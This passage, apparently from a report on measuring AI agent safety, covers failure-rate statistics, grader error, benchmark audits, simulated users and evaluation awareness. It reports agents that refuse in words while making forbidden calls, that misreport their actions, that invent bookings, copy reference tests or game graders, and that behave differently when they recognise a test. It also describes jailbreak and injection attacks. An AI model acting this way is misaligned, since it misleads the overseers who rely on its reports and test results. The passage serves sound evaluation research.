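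Estimating a failure rate takes much more evidence than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate close to that of human drivers to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. That precision requires about 96 observed failures, whatever the system. If the office assistant failed in 0.375% of tasks, as in the earlier example, the developer would need about 25,500 independent runs to measure the rate that precisely. This is feasible because simulated office work is much cheaper than driving, but a rate of one in a million would require about 96 million runs.

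### Getting more information from each run

A developer who knows something about where failures occur can use *stratified sampling* to get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs. The developer divides the tasks into groups, tests each group separately and weights each group's result by its share of deployment. The estimate is most precise when each group's number of runs is proportional to its share of deployment multiplied by how much outcomes vary within it.

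The earlier mix had 95% routine, 4% ambiguous and 1% hostile tasks, with failure rates of 0.1%, 2% and 20%. For estimating the overall failure rate, the best split of 1,000 runs is about 758 routine, 141 ambiguous and 101 hostile. This split is as precise as about 2,400 runs drawn at random from the workload, a modest gain. The gain is much larger for estimating expected harm, with severities of 1, 5 and 100 as before. The best split is then about 66 routine, 61 ambiguous and 873 hostile runs, which is as precise as about 95,000 random runs.

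Under that second design, even if all 66 routine runs passed, the routine failure rate could still be as high as about 4.5%, or more than 2,000 failures a day. The split also relies on rough pre-test guesses about the failure rates. If the developer has put a dangerous kind of task in the wrong group, or in none, stratification won't reveal the mistake.

*Importance sampling* goes further and makes the failures themselves more common, then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues apply it to a model's random choice of words. They build a deliberately unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, computed from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples. They draw $k$ responses $x_i$ from the unsafe version and estimate the original model's failure rate as

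$$\hat f=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version give to the response, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the grader judges it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. A version that is too different from the original would make the weights erratic, so the researchers blend the two models or hand over to the original after the opening words.

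This method matched brute-force sampling estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could check the method's estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. Their much smaller estimates, some below one in a billion, are therefore hard to confirm.

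The experiments covered single replies from chat models, and extending the method to agents would be difficult. The developer needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents its model usually lacks. For conversations of several turns, Angell and colleagues' formula multiplies the probability ratios of all the turns together and also requires a simulated user. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a run a weight of over 9,000, and a few runs with such large weights can dominate the estimate. The unsafe version must also fail in the ways the original does. A vector that weakens refusals might produce many harmful answers without making the assistant any more likely to attach the wrong file.

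The third approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest inputs in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that each query has its own probability $p$ of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if no single sample shows it. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggest that among the riskiest queries the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

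$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. They can then use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many system prompts. They forecast the highest probability of a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under any prompt, and the share of prompts under which the model would choose such an answer.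 They acknowledge that these answers might not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations.

The main assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This would fail if attackers adapted to the model or employees discovered new uses for the assistant. The "deployments" in these experiments were larger sets of generated queries, so the results support extrapolating to more queries, but the experiments did not test extrapolating to real deployment.

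Angell and colleagues more recently tested the general idea, using their own probability estimates instead of the fixed target sentences that Jones and colleagues mostly used. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to an evaluation set and 70% to a mock deployment, and the evaluation set predicted the worst-case risk in the mock deployment well. But the requests were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so a random division would put versions of nearly every original in both sets. This was probably an easier test than forecasting the risk from new kinds of request.

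The developer can't yet extrapolate for the office assistant, because that takes at least ten scenarios with measurable leak probabilities, and five runs of each scenario without a leak provide none. When Jones and colleagues measured probabilities by repeated sampling, they took 100 outputs per query, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had shown the behaviour. The developer would need 20,000 runs, 100 for each of 200 scenarios, before fitting the line.

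### Correcting for grader error

Everything so far assumes that the grader is right. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe runs that it correctly passes. If the true failure rate is $f$, the grader flags

$$f_{\text{obs}}=f\cdot\text{sensitivity}+(1-f)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $f$ gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

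$$f=\frac{f_{\text{obs}}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a different version of the assistant has an observed leak rate of 1.2%, measured with a grader that has 99% specificity and 80% sensitivity. The corrected rate is 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%. Of the 12 flagged runs in 1,000, about ten are false alarms and two are leaks. The observed rate is almost five times the corrected rate, even though the grader wrongly flags only one safe run in a hundred.

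When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. At 99.5% the corrected rate would be 0.88%, and at 98.5% it would be below zero, so the assumed specificity would be inconsistent with the observed count. If the developer measured the 99% on 1,000 safe runs, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points either way, and the true leak rate could be anything from zero to about 1%. The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on test runs as on the cases used to check it. Deliberately tricky cases can make the grader look worse than it is on ordinary runs.

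A person can easily catch false alarms by reading all 12 flagged runs. Missed leaks are harder to find. If someone reads 100 of the 988 unflagged runs and finds no leaks, then by the rule of three, up to about 3% of the unflagged runs, or about 30, could still contain one. Planting known leaks in runs and counting how many the grader catches is more efficient, provided the planted leaks resemble real ones.

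When a test finds no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate must also account for those the grader misses. A grader with 80% sensitivity detects only four fifths of leaks, so the limit rises from $3/n$ to $3/(0.8n)$. For 333 effective runs that is about 1.1%, so the release memo's count of zero is compatible with some 560 leaks a day.

### What audits of scoring have found

The correction requires a known error rate, and audits have found scoring faults that nobody had measured. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) describes some from Daniel Kang's research group. In one task from τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, a user asks the agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket and refuses. An agent that did nothing also passed, and it outscored one of OpenAI's small reasoning models. Kang also reports that 31% of the Sakana AI programs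 marked correct by the benchmark KernelBench were wrong, and that fixing errors in SWE-bench Verified changed 24% of the leaderboard rankings.

An agent that does nothing is the extreme case of "security by incompetence" on a safety test. For example, an assistant that never opened its mailbox would get a perfect score on the developer's leak test. Running such an agent as a control takes almost no effort and shows how much of a good score an agent can get without good judgement.

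Errors on the same benchmark can also fail agents that deserved to pass. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated user, and eight had database or grading errors. (Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard for agents, gives the number of faulty tasks as 24.) Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding undeserved failures than undeserved passes.

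In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated user pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Correcting the faulty tasks would not have revealed that difference, because the headline score does not measure it.

Some passes are undeserved because of how the agent got them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) lists examples from programming and tool-use benchmarks. In one, the agent downloaded the complete reference test file from the project's public repository and copied it instead of writing its own from the specification. A grader that checks only the finished file cannot detect this kind of copying.

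A grader that reads only the transcript can also miss violations. *REDAgentBench* (2026), by Chen and colleagues, runs 1,661 attack cases against agents with sandboxed mail, banking, browser, workspace and file services, and checks the state of those services for violations. Attacks succeeded in about 66% of cases on average. According to a summary by the software blogger Daniel Vaughan, graders that read only the transcript gave success rates 7.7 to 11.7 percentage points lower. If those graders raised no false alarms, they caught between 82% and 88% of the violations. In nearly 18% of the confirmed harmful runs, the agent stated the rule that applied and then broke it, so a grader that gave credit for stating the rule would have been even less accurate.

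Service records can also miss failures. In one task from the Era by Eon benchmark, the system rejected an agent's note, leaving the record unchanged, and the agent then gave the clinic a false report. In another, the agent repeated a planted claim that the company had approved a 20% credit for a customer. Neither violation would show up as a database change, so the benchmark checks the agent's answer as well as its actions.

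*WeClawArena* (2026), a test environment for agents that work for different users, sets a stricter standard for what a grader may conclude. If an agent can send a message or change a file by a route that the system doesn't record, the run can't support a reliable claim about whether an attack succeeded. When an attack has no visible effect, the result is "success not observed", unless the record shows that the agent refused or that a control blocked the attack. The benchmark also excludes runs with missing logs or a crashed grader from its totals, which is reasonable as long as readers can see how many were excluded. If the office assistant's developer had excluded 20 unscorable runs out of 1,000, and all 20 were leaks, the true rate in the test would have been 2%.

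## Simulated tools, data and users

Even a perfect grader can only score how the assistant behaved in the simulated office that the developer built. The developer has to simulate replies to tool calls, the stored mail and files behind those replies, errors, other people, and the consequences of the assistant's actions. A mistake in any of these can raise or lower the measured failure rate, and it isn't always obvious which.

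### Tests that leave out action

Questionnaires supply no tools, files or colleagues. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave, because the agent's situation differs in four ways. An agent has to find the relevant facts in a stream of mail and files, while a questionnaire states them and usually makes the moral issue obvious. The agent builds its own plan out of many small tool calls, each of which may look harmless, while most questionnaires offer a few options to choose from. Its environment also responds to every step, so an early mistake can lead to later ones. Finally, the scaffold adds memory and instructions to plan, which change how the model works through a problem. In one experiment the paper cites, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate in an arithmetic game from about 7% to as much as 74%.

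Much of this evidence concerns skill, and a change in skill doesn't show that a model has become more or less willing to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary. The most relevant studies they cite found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. In such cases a questionnaire gives too low a failure rate. It could also give too high a rate, for example if a model picks a dramatic option in a story that it would never pursue during ordinary office work.

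In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models said with what they did in the same run. They gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, along with requests for data that was forbidden under the rules. Five of the seven requests in each field used a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. One version of the system prompt was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools first. With control requests and repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable runs. They used fixed rules to identify forbidden calls and pattern matching to identify refusals in the model's final message.

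The table shows how often the models made no forbidden call when asked for off-limits data.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Even with the safety prompt, 219 runs, or about 5%, combined a refusal in words with a forbidden call, and every model had some. How far a refusal can be trusted depends on a conditional probability:

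$$P(\text{forbidden call}\mid\text{refusal})=\frac{\text{runs with a refusal and a forbidden call}}{\text{runs with a refusal}}$$

With the safety prompt, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). A grader that read only the final message would have passed all 211, so grading only the text understates the failure rate.

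The size of the gap depends partly on the mock tools. They return all their data whatever the agent asks for, with no login or permission check, and in four of the six fields any call to a tool that holds sensitive data counts as forbidden. A real database would reject some of these calls. The figures can therefore support claims about what models attempt, but they overestimate how much data would get out. When the researchers blocked forbidden calls, they detected no drop in how often the models tried them, but with the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which personal data reached the final answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

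The tool call comes before the final message, so some models may have looked something up, seen what it was and then declined to pass it on. That would break a rule about who may open a payroll file, but not a rule against sending payroll data outside the company.

Claude's lead in the table is also weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because with the neutral prompt Claude called no tool in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. The comparison limited to those runs is closer to an office assistant's situation, since an assistant has to use its tools to be useful.

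### Replies from tools that don't exist

Once a test includes actions, something has to respond to them. ToolEmu showed in 2023 that a language model could do this for almost any tool. Ruan, Dong and colleagues describe the method in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*:

1. Testers write a description of each tool: what it does, which arguments it takes, what it returns and which errors it can raise. They write no working code.
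2. The agent reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then makes a call.
3. The emulator, GPT-4, receives the descriptions, the call and the record of the run so far, and writes a reply that such a tool might plausibly give.
4. The agent reads the reply and makes its next call, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes.
5. GPT-4, with a different prompt, reads the whole trajectory and judges whether the agent did something risky.

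In an adversarial version, the emulator is also given the risks being tested and sets up a situation where a careless agent will run into them. If the instruction is to clear out old files, for example, it might put the only copy of a contract among them. This finds failures quickly, but the resulting failure rate overestimates the rate in ordinary use.

Ruan and colleagues had human reviewers check a sample of the results. The reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would also be failures in the real world. In the rest, the emulator had produced something implausible or the automatic judge had scored the run incorrectly. The safest agent tested failed in 23.9% of cases according to the automatic judge. If 68.8% of those failures were genuine, its failure rate would be about 16%.

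That correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the failures that ToolEmu missed. The human checkers also mostly judged plausibility from the tool's description. In one small comparison, the researchers reproduced six of seven severe emulated failures on a real command line. The automatic judge was only moderately reliable. Cartagena and Teixeira report its agreement with human annotators as 0.478, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human annotators agreed with each other about as much, which suggests that many of the cases were hard to judge.

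Emulated tools also have no database behind them. The emulator's only memory is the record in its prompt, so in a long run it may show an email that the agent has already deleted or report a bank balance that contradicts an earlier one. Such a contradiction could cause a careful agent to make a mistake or reveal that the environment is simulated, and it is unknown whether this makes agents look safer or less safe than they are. OpenAI reduces the problem in its replayed coding tasks by giving its tool simulator a snapshot of the code.

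Another option is to write the tools' replies before the test. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to prepare a list for each tool that matches possible arguments to replies. Identifiers must match exactly, while free text only has to match in meaning. At least two people check every scenario. Of the 580 scenarios, 182 include a complication such as missing data, several matching records or an instruction hidden in the text.

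Prepared replies are consistent, but they only cover situations the writers foresaw. Naik and colleagues also dropped scenarios that had several equally good solutions, because their scores were unstable. Real office work includes many such tasks, so leaving them out probably makes agents look more reliable than they are. Even so, the best configuration scored only 74.8%. The stronger models failed mainly by omitting a necessary call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent frameworks in the test and has an interest in selling safeguards for agents.

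### Real software and injected faults

A test that runs real software doesn't have to invent the tools' replies. In the containers that Vijayvargiya and colleagues built for OpenAgentSafety, a deleted file stays deleted and a mistyped command returns a real error. Among tasks where the agent reached the risky point, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved unsafely in 51.2% and agents using OpenAI's o3-mini in 72.7%. The researchers wrote the tasks to provoke unsafe behaviour, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary workload would produce.

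Locally installed software is also unrealistically reliable, with no overloaded servers or dropped connections. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds such faults to existing benchmarks by placing a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy decrypts each page, lets it through or replaces it with a fault, and encrypts it again. The tester chooses which page fails and how often, without changing the agent or the benchmark.

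Kara and colleagues ran agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on three web benchmarks. A network error was a ten-second delay and an error page, and a server error was HTTP status code 500. They also ran tests in which they told the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to refresh |
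|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 30% | 2% | 41% |

These are success rates when a fault occurs, so a developer still needs to know how often real connections fail. They also don't measure harm. On WebArena, the network error cut the average run from 12.6 steps to about 3, because agents gave up. An agent that gives up has fewer chances to do damage, so in that respect a simulator without faults overstates the rate of unsafe actions.

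If the connection drops after the bank has accepted a payment, however, an assistant that tries again may pay the invoice twice. The instruction that helped the WebVoyager agent recover could easily cause this. A simulator that doesn't reproduce such faults would therefore make the rate of double payments look too low. The effect on the overall failure rate is unknown until someone tests it with the assistant's own payment tool.

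Kara and colleagues also injected a pop-up offering free bitcoin. The GPT-4o agent clicked on it in 109 of 112 tasks, and in some runs agents continued their task on the fake website that opened. A benchmark that used only pages without such pop-ups would not have revealed this behavior.

### One set of tasks in two simulators

Even careful developers make different choices when they simulate the same office. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) reports on a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea in June 2026. The institutes wrote 12 routine tasks with no attacker in them and tested agents built on three unnamed models. In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends out a summary of the previous meeting, but the notes also mention that the agent's own side may sue. Each institute built its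 own simulator and ran each task ten times per model, with a fourth model playing the user and grading the results.

The institutes put more effort into realism than most. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, and some were live services. The institutes gave the data plausible dates and left unrelated files in the folders. Unrelated files matter in a leak test because an agent with five tidy files has little chance of picking up the wrong one, so a test in a sparse simulator will probably find too few leaks.

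The two simulators still gave different scores. On the six tasks that Singapore wrote, Model B completed 58.3% of runs with no error of any kind in Singapore's simulator and 35.0% in Korea's. Almost all of that difference came from whether it did the job correctly, since its share of fully safe runs was 100% in Singapore's simulator and 98.3% in Korea's. For Models A and C, the share of error-free runs differed by less than four points between simulators. Model B met the largest share of the safety criteria in both. Model C had more fully safe runs than Model A in Singapore's simulator (55.0% against 51.7%) but fewer in Korea's (47.5% against 56.7%). With only six tasks, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

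Task completion did not indicate safety. In another task, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop asks who the supplier is and what it charges. In every one of Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three models did everything required but broke at least one safety rule. In a refund task, one agent listed the customer's internal risk flags in a message to that customer and then reported that it hadn't revealed them, another case of an agent's words not matching its actions.

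Baek and colleagues also recorded safety criteria that were never tested, for example because the agent didn't send the relevant email. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, this applied to 67 of Model C's 350 criteria. The model met 227 of the remaining 283, or 80.2%. If all 350 had been tested, the result could have been anywhere from 64.9%, if the model met none of the 67, to 84.0%, if it met all of them. A report that counts untested criteria as passes gives the highest figure in that range.

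Some problems came from the simulation itself. In the flight-booking task, one agent had its card rejected, decided that it was on a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, made up a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment" and added it to the calendar. Agents rarely said they were in a test, and did so only in this task. The effect on the failure rate is unclear, because an agent that stops taking a booking seriously may invent more but expose less real data. Models that recognise a test without mentioning it are a larger problem, and reading transcripts may not reveal them.

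The simulated user also made mistakes. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it slipped into the role of the assistant and offered to do the agent's job. The conversations usually recovered within a few turns, with no apparent effect on the scores. Invented facts were more serious. When one agent said that it couldn't verify a booking, the simulated user supplied a confirmation number, flight times and a price, all invented. An agent that acts on such a statement may get the blame for an error it didn't start, which can raise the failure rate. In another run, the agent reported that it couldn't complete the booking and asked for more information, but the simulated user replied that it would book the flight itself, which ended the test. This kind of mistake can lower the failure rate. Giving the simulated user more background reduced both kinds.

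Simulated actions also lack real consequences. In an onboarding task, agents sometimes guessed an email address instead of looking it up, and in six cases they chose the same plausible but wrong domain. A message sent to that domain goes nowhere in a closed simulator, but on the internet it might bounce or give a stranger a new employee's details. A test that records the wrong address as a clerical error will report too few leaks.

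### How simulated users differ from people

The largest comparison so far comes from Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was the same throughout.

In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes two conversations from the study. In one, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, didn't know which order it was and needed eight turns. In the other, GPT-4o played the same customer, wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also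 tended to give more details at once and use less accusatory language.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the agent look better than it was. Four models trained to imitate users or human conversation made it look worse, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how poorly those models played the role.

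Simulated customers that sound more human do not necessarily produce more realistic success rates. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates within each group. With GPT-4o as the customer, success rates differed from those with human customers by an average of 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Yet GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for matching people's style. When the researchers rewrote another simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some features became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its success rates moved further from the human ones.

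All of this concerns task success, and the effect on safety could differ from harm to harm. A customer who gives full details at the start makes the agent less likely to open the wrong person's record. If a customer accepts the first refusal, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have given in to the third request, as the agents in the laptop task did. Cooperative simulated users therefore probably make the failure rate for leaks and improper refunds look too low. The people in the study were also playing a part, and had no money or travel plans at stake.

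Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used people who did have something at stake. A Chinese matchmaking company had used an AI agent to sell its service, and Chen analysed 2,790 of the resulting conversations. In 793 of them, the customer is known to have paid. Chen stopped real conversations at several points, gave the simulator everything up to there and asked for the customer's next message. Another model then placed the real and the simulated message on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). If $D$ is the simulated score minus the real one, averaged over a conversation, the study's main measure is

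$$\Delta=\overline{D}_{\text{non-buyers}}-\overline{D}_{\text{buyers}}$$

In the 374 conversations used for this comparison, the simulator closely matched people who went on to buy, with an average $D$ of +0.09, but made non-buyers too interested, at +0.40. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the overall bias to a fifth of its original size, but $\Delta$ barely changed because the simulator now made buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the simulator cannot identify which customers should lose interest.

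The measure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations so far, and half of them will eventually buy. In their next message, 40 of the 50 non-buyers resist, and so do 10 of the 50 buyers. An ideal simulator has no information about who will buy, so it would simulate resistance half the time in both groups. It would appear to understate the non-buyers' resistance (50% against 80%) and overstate the buyers' (50% against 20%). Even a simulator that is exactly right on average should therefore show some positive $\Delta$. The simulator with the revised prompt shows much the same pattern.

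The overall bias is stronger evidence. In both groups, the original simulator overstated customers' interest. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still weighing the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. A company that used the simulator to test for pressure selling would see customers carry on politely where real ones would leave, and could easily miss the harm. Chen compared only single messages, so the study doesn't show how far a whole simulated conversation would drift from a real one.

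In medicine, results with simulated and real users differed enough to reverse the practical conclusion. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, 2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever source they liked. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without a chatbot.

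When the researchers replaced the people with simulated patients, the figure was 60.7%. The simulation showed that performance drops in conversation, but it understated the drop and did not predict where people would go wrong. Real participants often left out symptoms or failed to take up a correct suggestion. A developer who relied on simulated patients would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot helped people.

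### The office assistant's leak test

The developer's 1,000 clean runs came from a simulator with its own simplifications. The table lists some that a developer could easily make and their likely effect on the measured leak rate.

| Shortcut in the simulated office | Measured leak rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The grader reads only the assistant's final message | Too low | A refusal in words can accompany a forwarded payroll file |
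| The payroll tool gives records to anyone who asks | Too high | The real system would block some requests |
| The mailbox holds a few tidy emails | Probably too low | The assistant has little sensitive material to include by accident |
| The mail server accepts any address | Too low, if the grader ignores wrong addresses | A misdirected email harms nobody in the test |
| No tool ever fails | Unknown | The assistant might give up, or send a file by a less secure route |
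| A simulated manager invents an approval | Unknown | The assistant might release a file wrongly, or the grader might accept the approval as real |
| Colleagues accept the first refusal | Too low | The assistant never comes under pressure |

The developer can't assume that these errors cancel out. A payroll tool with no permission check might double the measured rate, while compliant colleagues might reduce it to a fifth, and the developer couldn't detect either error from the final number.

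A simulator can match colleagues' average behaviour and still underestimate how often an assistant leaks information. Suppose one request in ten comes from someone without permission, and half of those people argue when the assistant refuses, so 5% of tasks involve an insistent person without permission. If the assistant gives in to 4% of these people and never leaks otherwise, its true leak rate is 0.2%, or 100 leaks a day. A simulator might have colleagues argue in the correct share of all conversations, say 10%, but pick those conversations at random. Only 1% of simulated tasks would then involve an insistent person without permission, and the leak rate would be 0.04%, or 20 a day. The chance of seeing no leaks in 1,000 independent runs would be about 67% in this simulator and about 14% in a faithful one.

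The developer can avoid the difficulty in Chen's measure by comparing real and simulated colleagues within groups known in advance, such as people with and without permission, instead of grouping them by outcome. Tallam proposes three checks against real records: whether simulated users behave like real ones, whether they react to the agent in the same way, and whether they pick the same winner in several pairs of agent versions. She points out that the records should include abandoned conversations, since otherwise they leave out the people who gave up. A simulator that passes only the third check can help the developer choose between two versions of the assistant but can't show how often either will leak.

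Where no records exist, Zhou and colleagues suggest having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every area and level of difficulty. For the office assistant, 300 sessions with employees would be affordable but far too few to measure a rare leak, since even with no failures they would only show that the rate is below about 1%. But they would show fairly precisely how often employees argue, forget details or ask for the wrong file. The developer could then correct the simulated colleagues and rerun the large test, although it would need a separate simulation for people who set out to steal data.

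## Models that recognise a test

Even with believable colleagues, a simulated office can contain clues that it isn't real, such as a mailbox with nothing older than three weeks or two tools that give different dates for the same payment. The agent that invented a flight reservation in the joint test by Singapore and Korea stated its reason, but other models may act on such clues without leaving a trace in the transcript.

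### Noticing, saying, guessing and acting

The term "evaluation awareness" covers four things that can occur separately. Suppose a simulated supplier's email tells the office assistant to forward the payroll file. The model may be able to say correctly, if asked, whether this run is a test or real work. It may mention the test in its reasoning. It may guess what the test measures, such as resistance to planted instructions or plain obedience. And it may act differently because of what it noticed or guessed, which is the only one of the four that changes the failure rate.

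Models' guesses about a test often take the form of metagaming, which is reasoning about graders, rewards and oversight. In an example on OpenAI's alignment blog, a model decides what to tell a company's board by asking which answer will earn the highest reward, and uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. Such a model is trying to please a grader, whether or not it has concluded that it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

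Researchers measure awareness in four main ways.

| Method | What the testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier question | Show a model the record of a run and ask whether it was a test | Whether the agent thought of this unprompted, or acted on it |
| Reading the reasoning | Search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested | Awareness that the agent doesn't express |
| Added cue | Tell the agent that it is being tested and compare its behaviour | Awareness it already had, and whether it believes the cue |
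| Internal probe | Train a simple classifier on the model's internal activations | Whether the model uses the information that the probe finds |

### How well models can tell

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, put the classifier question to 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They used 20 yes-or-no questions, four of them from earlier work, and for each model chose the set of up to five that worked best on a small sample. With $K$ questions, and $v_k=1$ when the answer to question $k$ points to a test, a transcript's score is

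$$P(\text{eval})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

The researchers summarise the scores as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

These figures depend on details of the measurement. A model can score near chance on questions that suit another model. The choice of model that wrote the real conversations accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and all the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

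Some of what looks like awareness is recognition of a format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models, of which 24 beat chance at recognising tests. The best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. When some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual, Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) separates format from two other cues, a memorised benchmark and a context that suggests someone is probing a particular skill. The cue a model relies on makes little difference to a safety score, because a model that becomes more careful whenever a prompt looks like an exam question will distort the score even if it has no concept of a test.

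*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, directly compared ordinary tests with real traffic. GPT-5.2 produced all the trajectories, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 classified them. The real and replayed traffic both came from ChatGPT conversations.

| Source of the trajectories | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
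|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| Three other capability tests | 98.9–99.9% | 0% | 0.84–16.91% |

The detector's reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

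The near-identical rates for real and replayed traffic are encouraging, but they come from ordinary chats without attachments, and GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A developer testing an unreleased model has to give it an older model's conversations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original writer's influence persisted even after another model regenerated the last nine messages. A replay of office work would also need simulated tool replies, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those can reveal that the environment is artificial.

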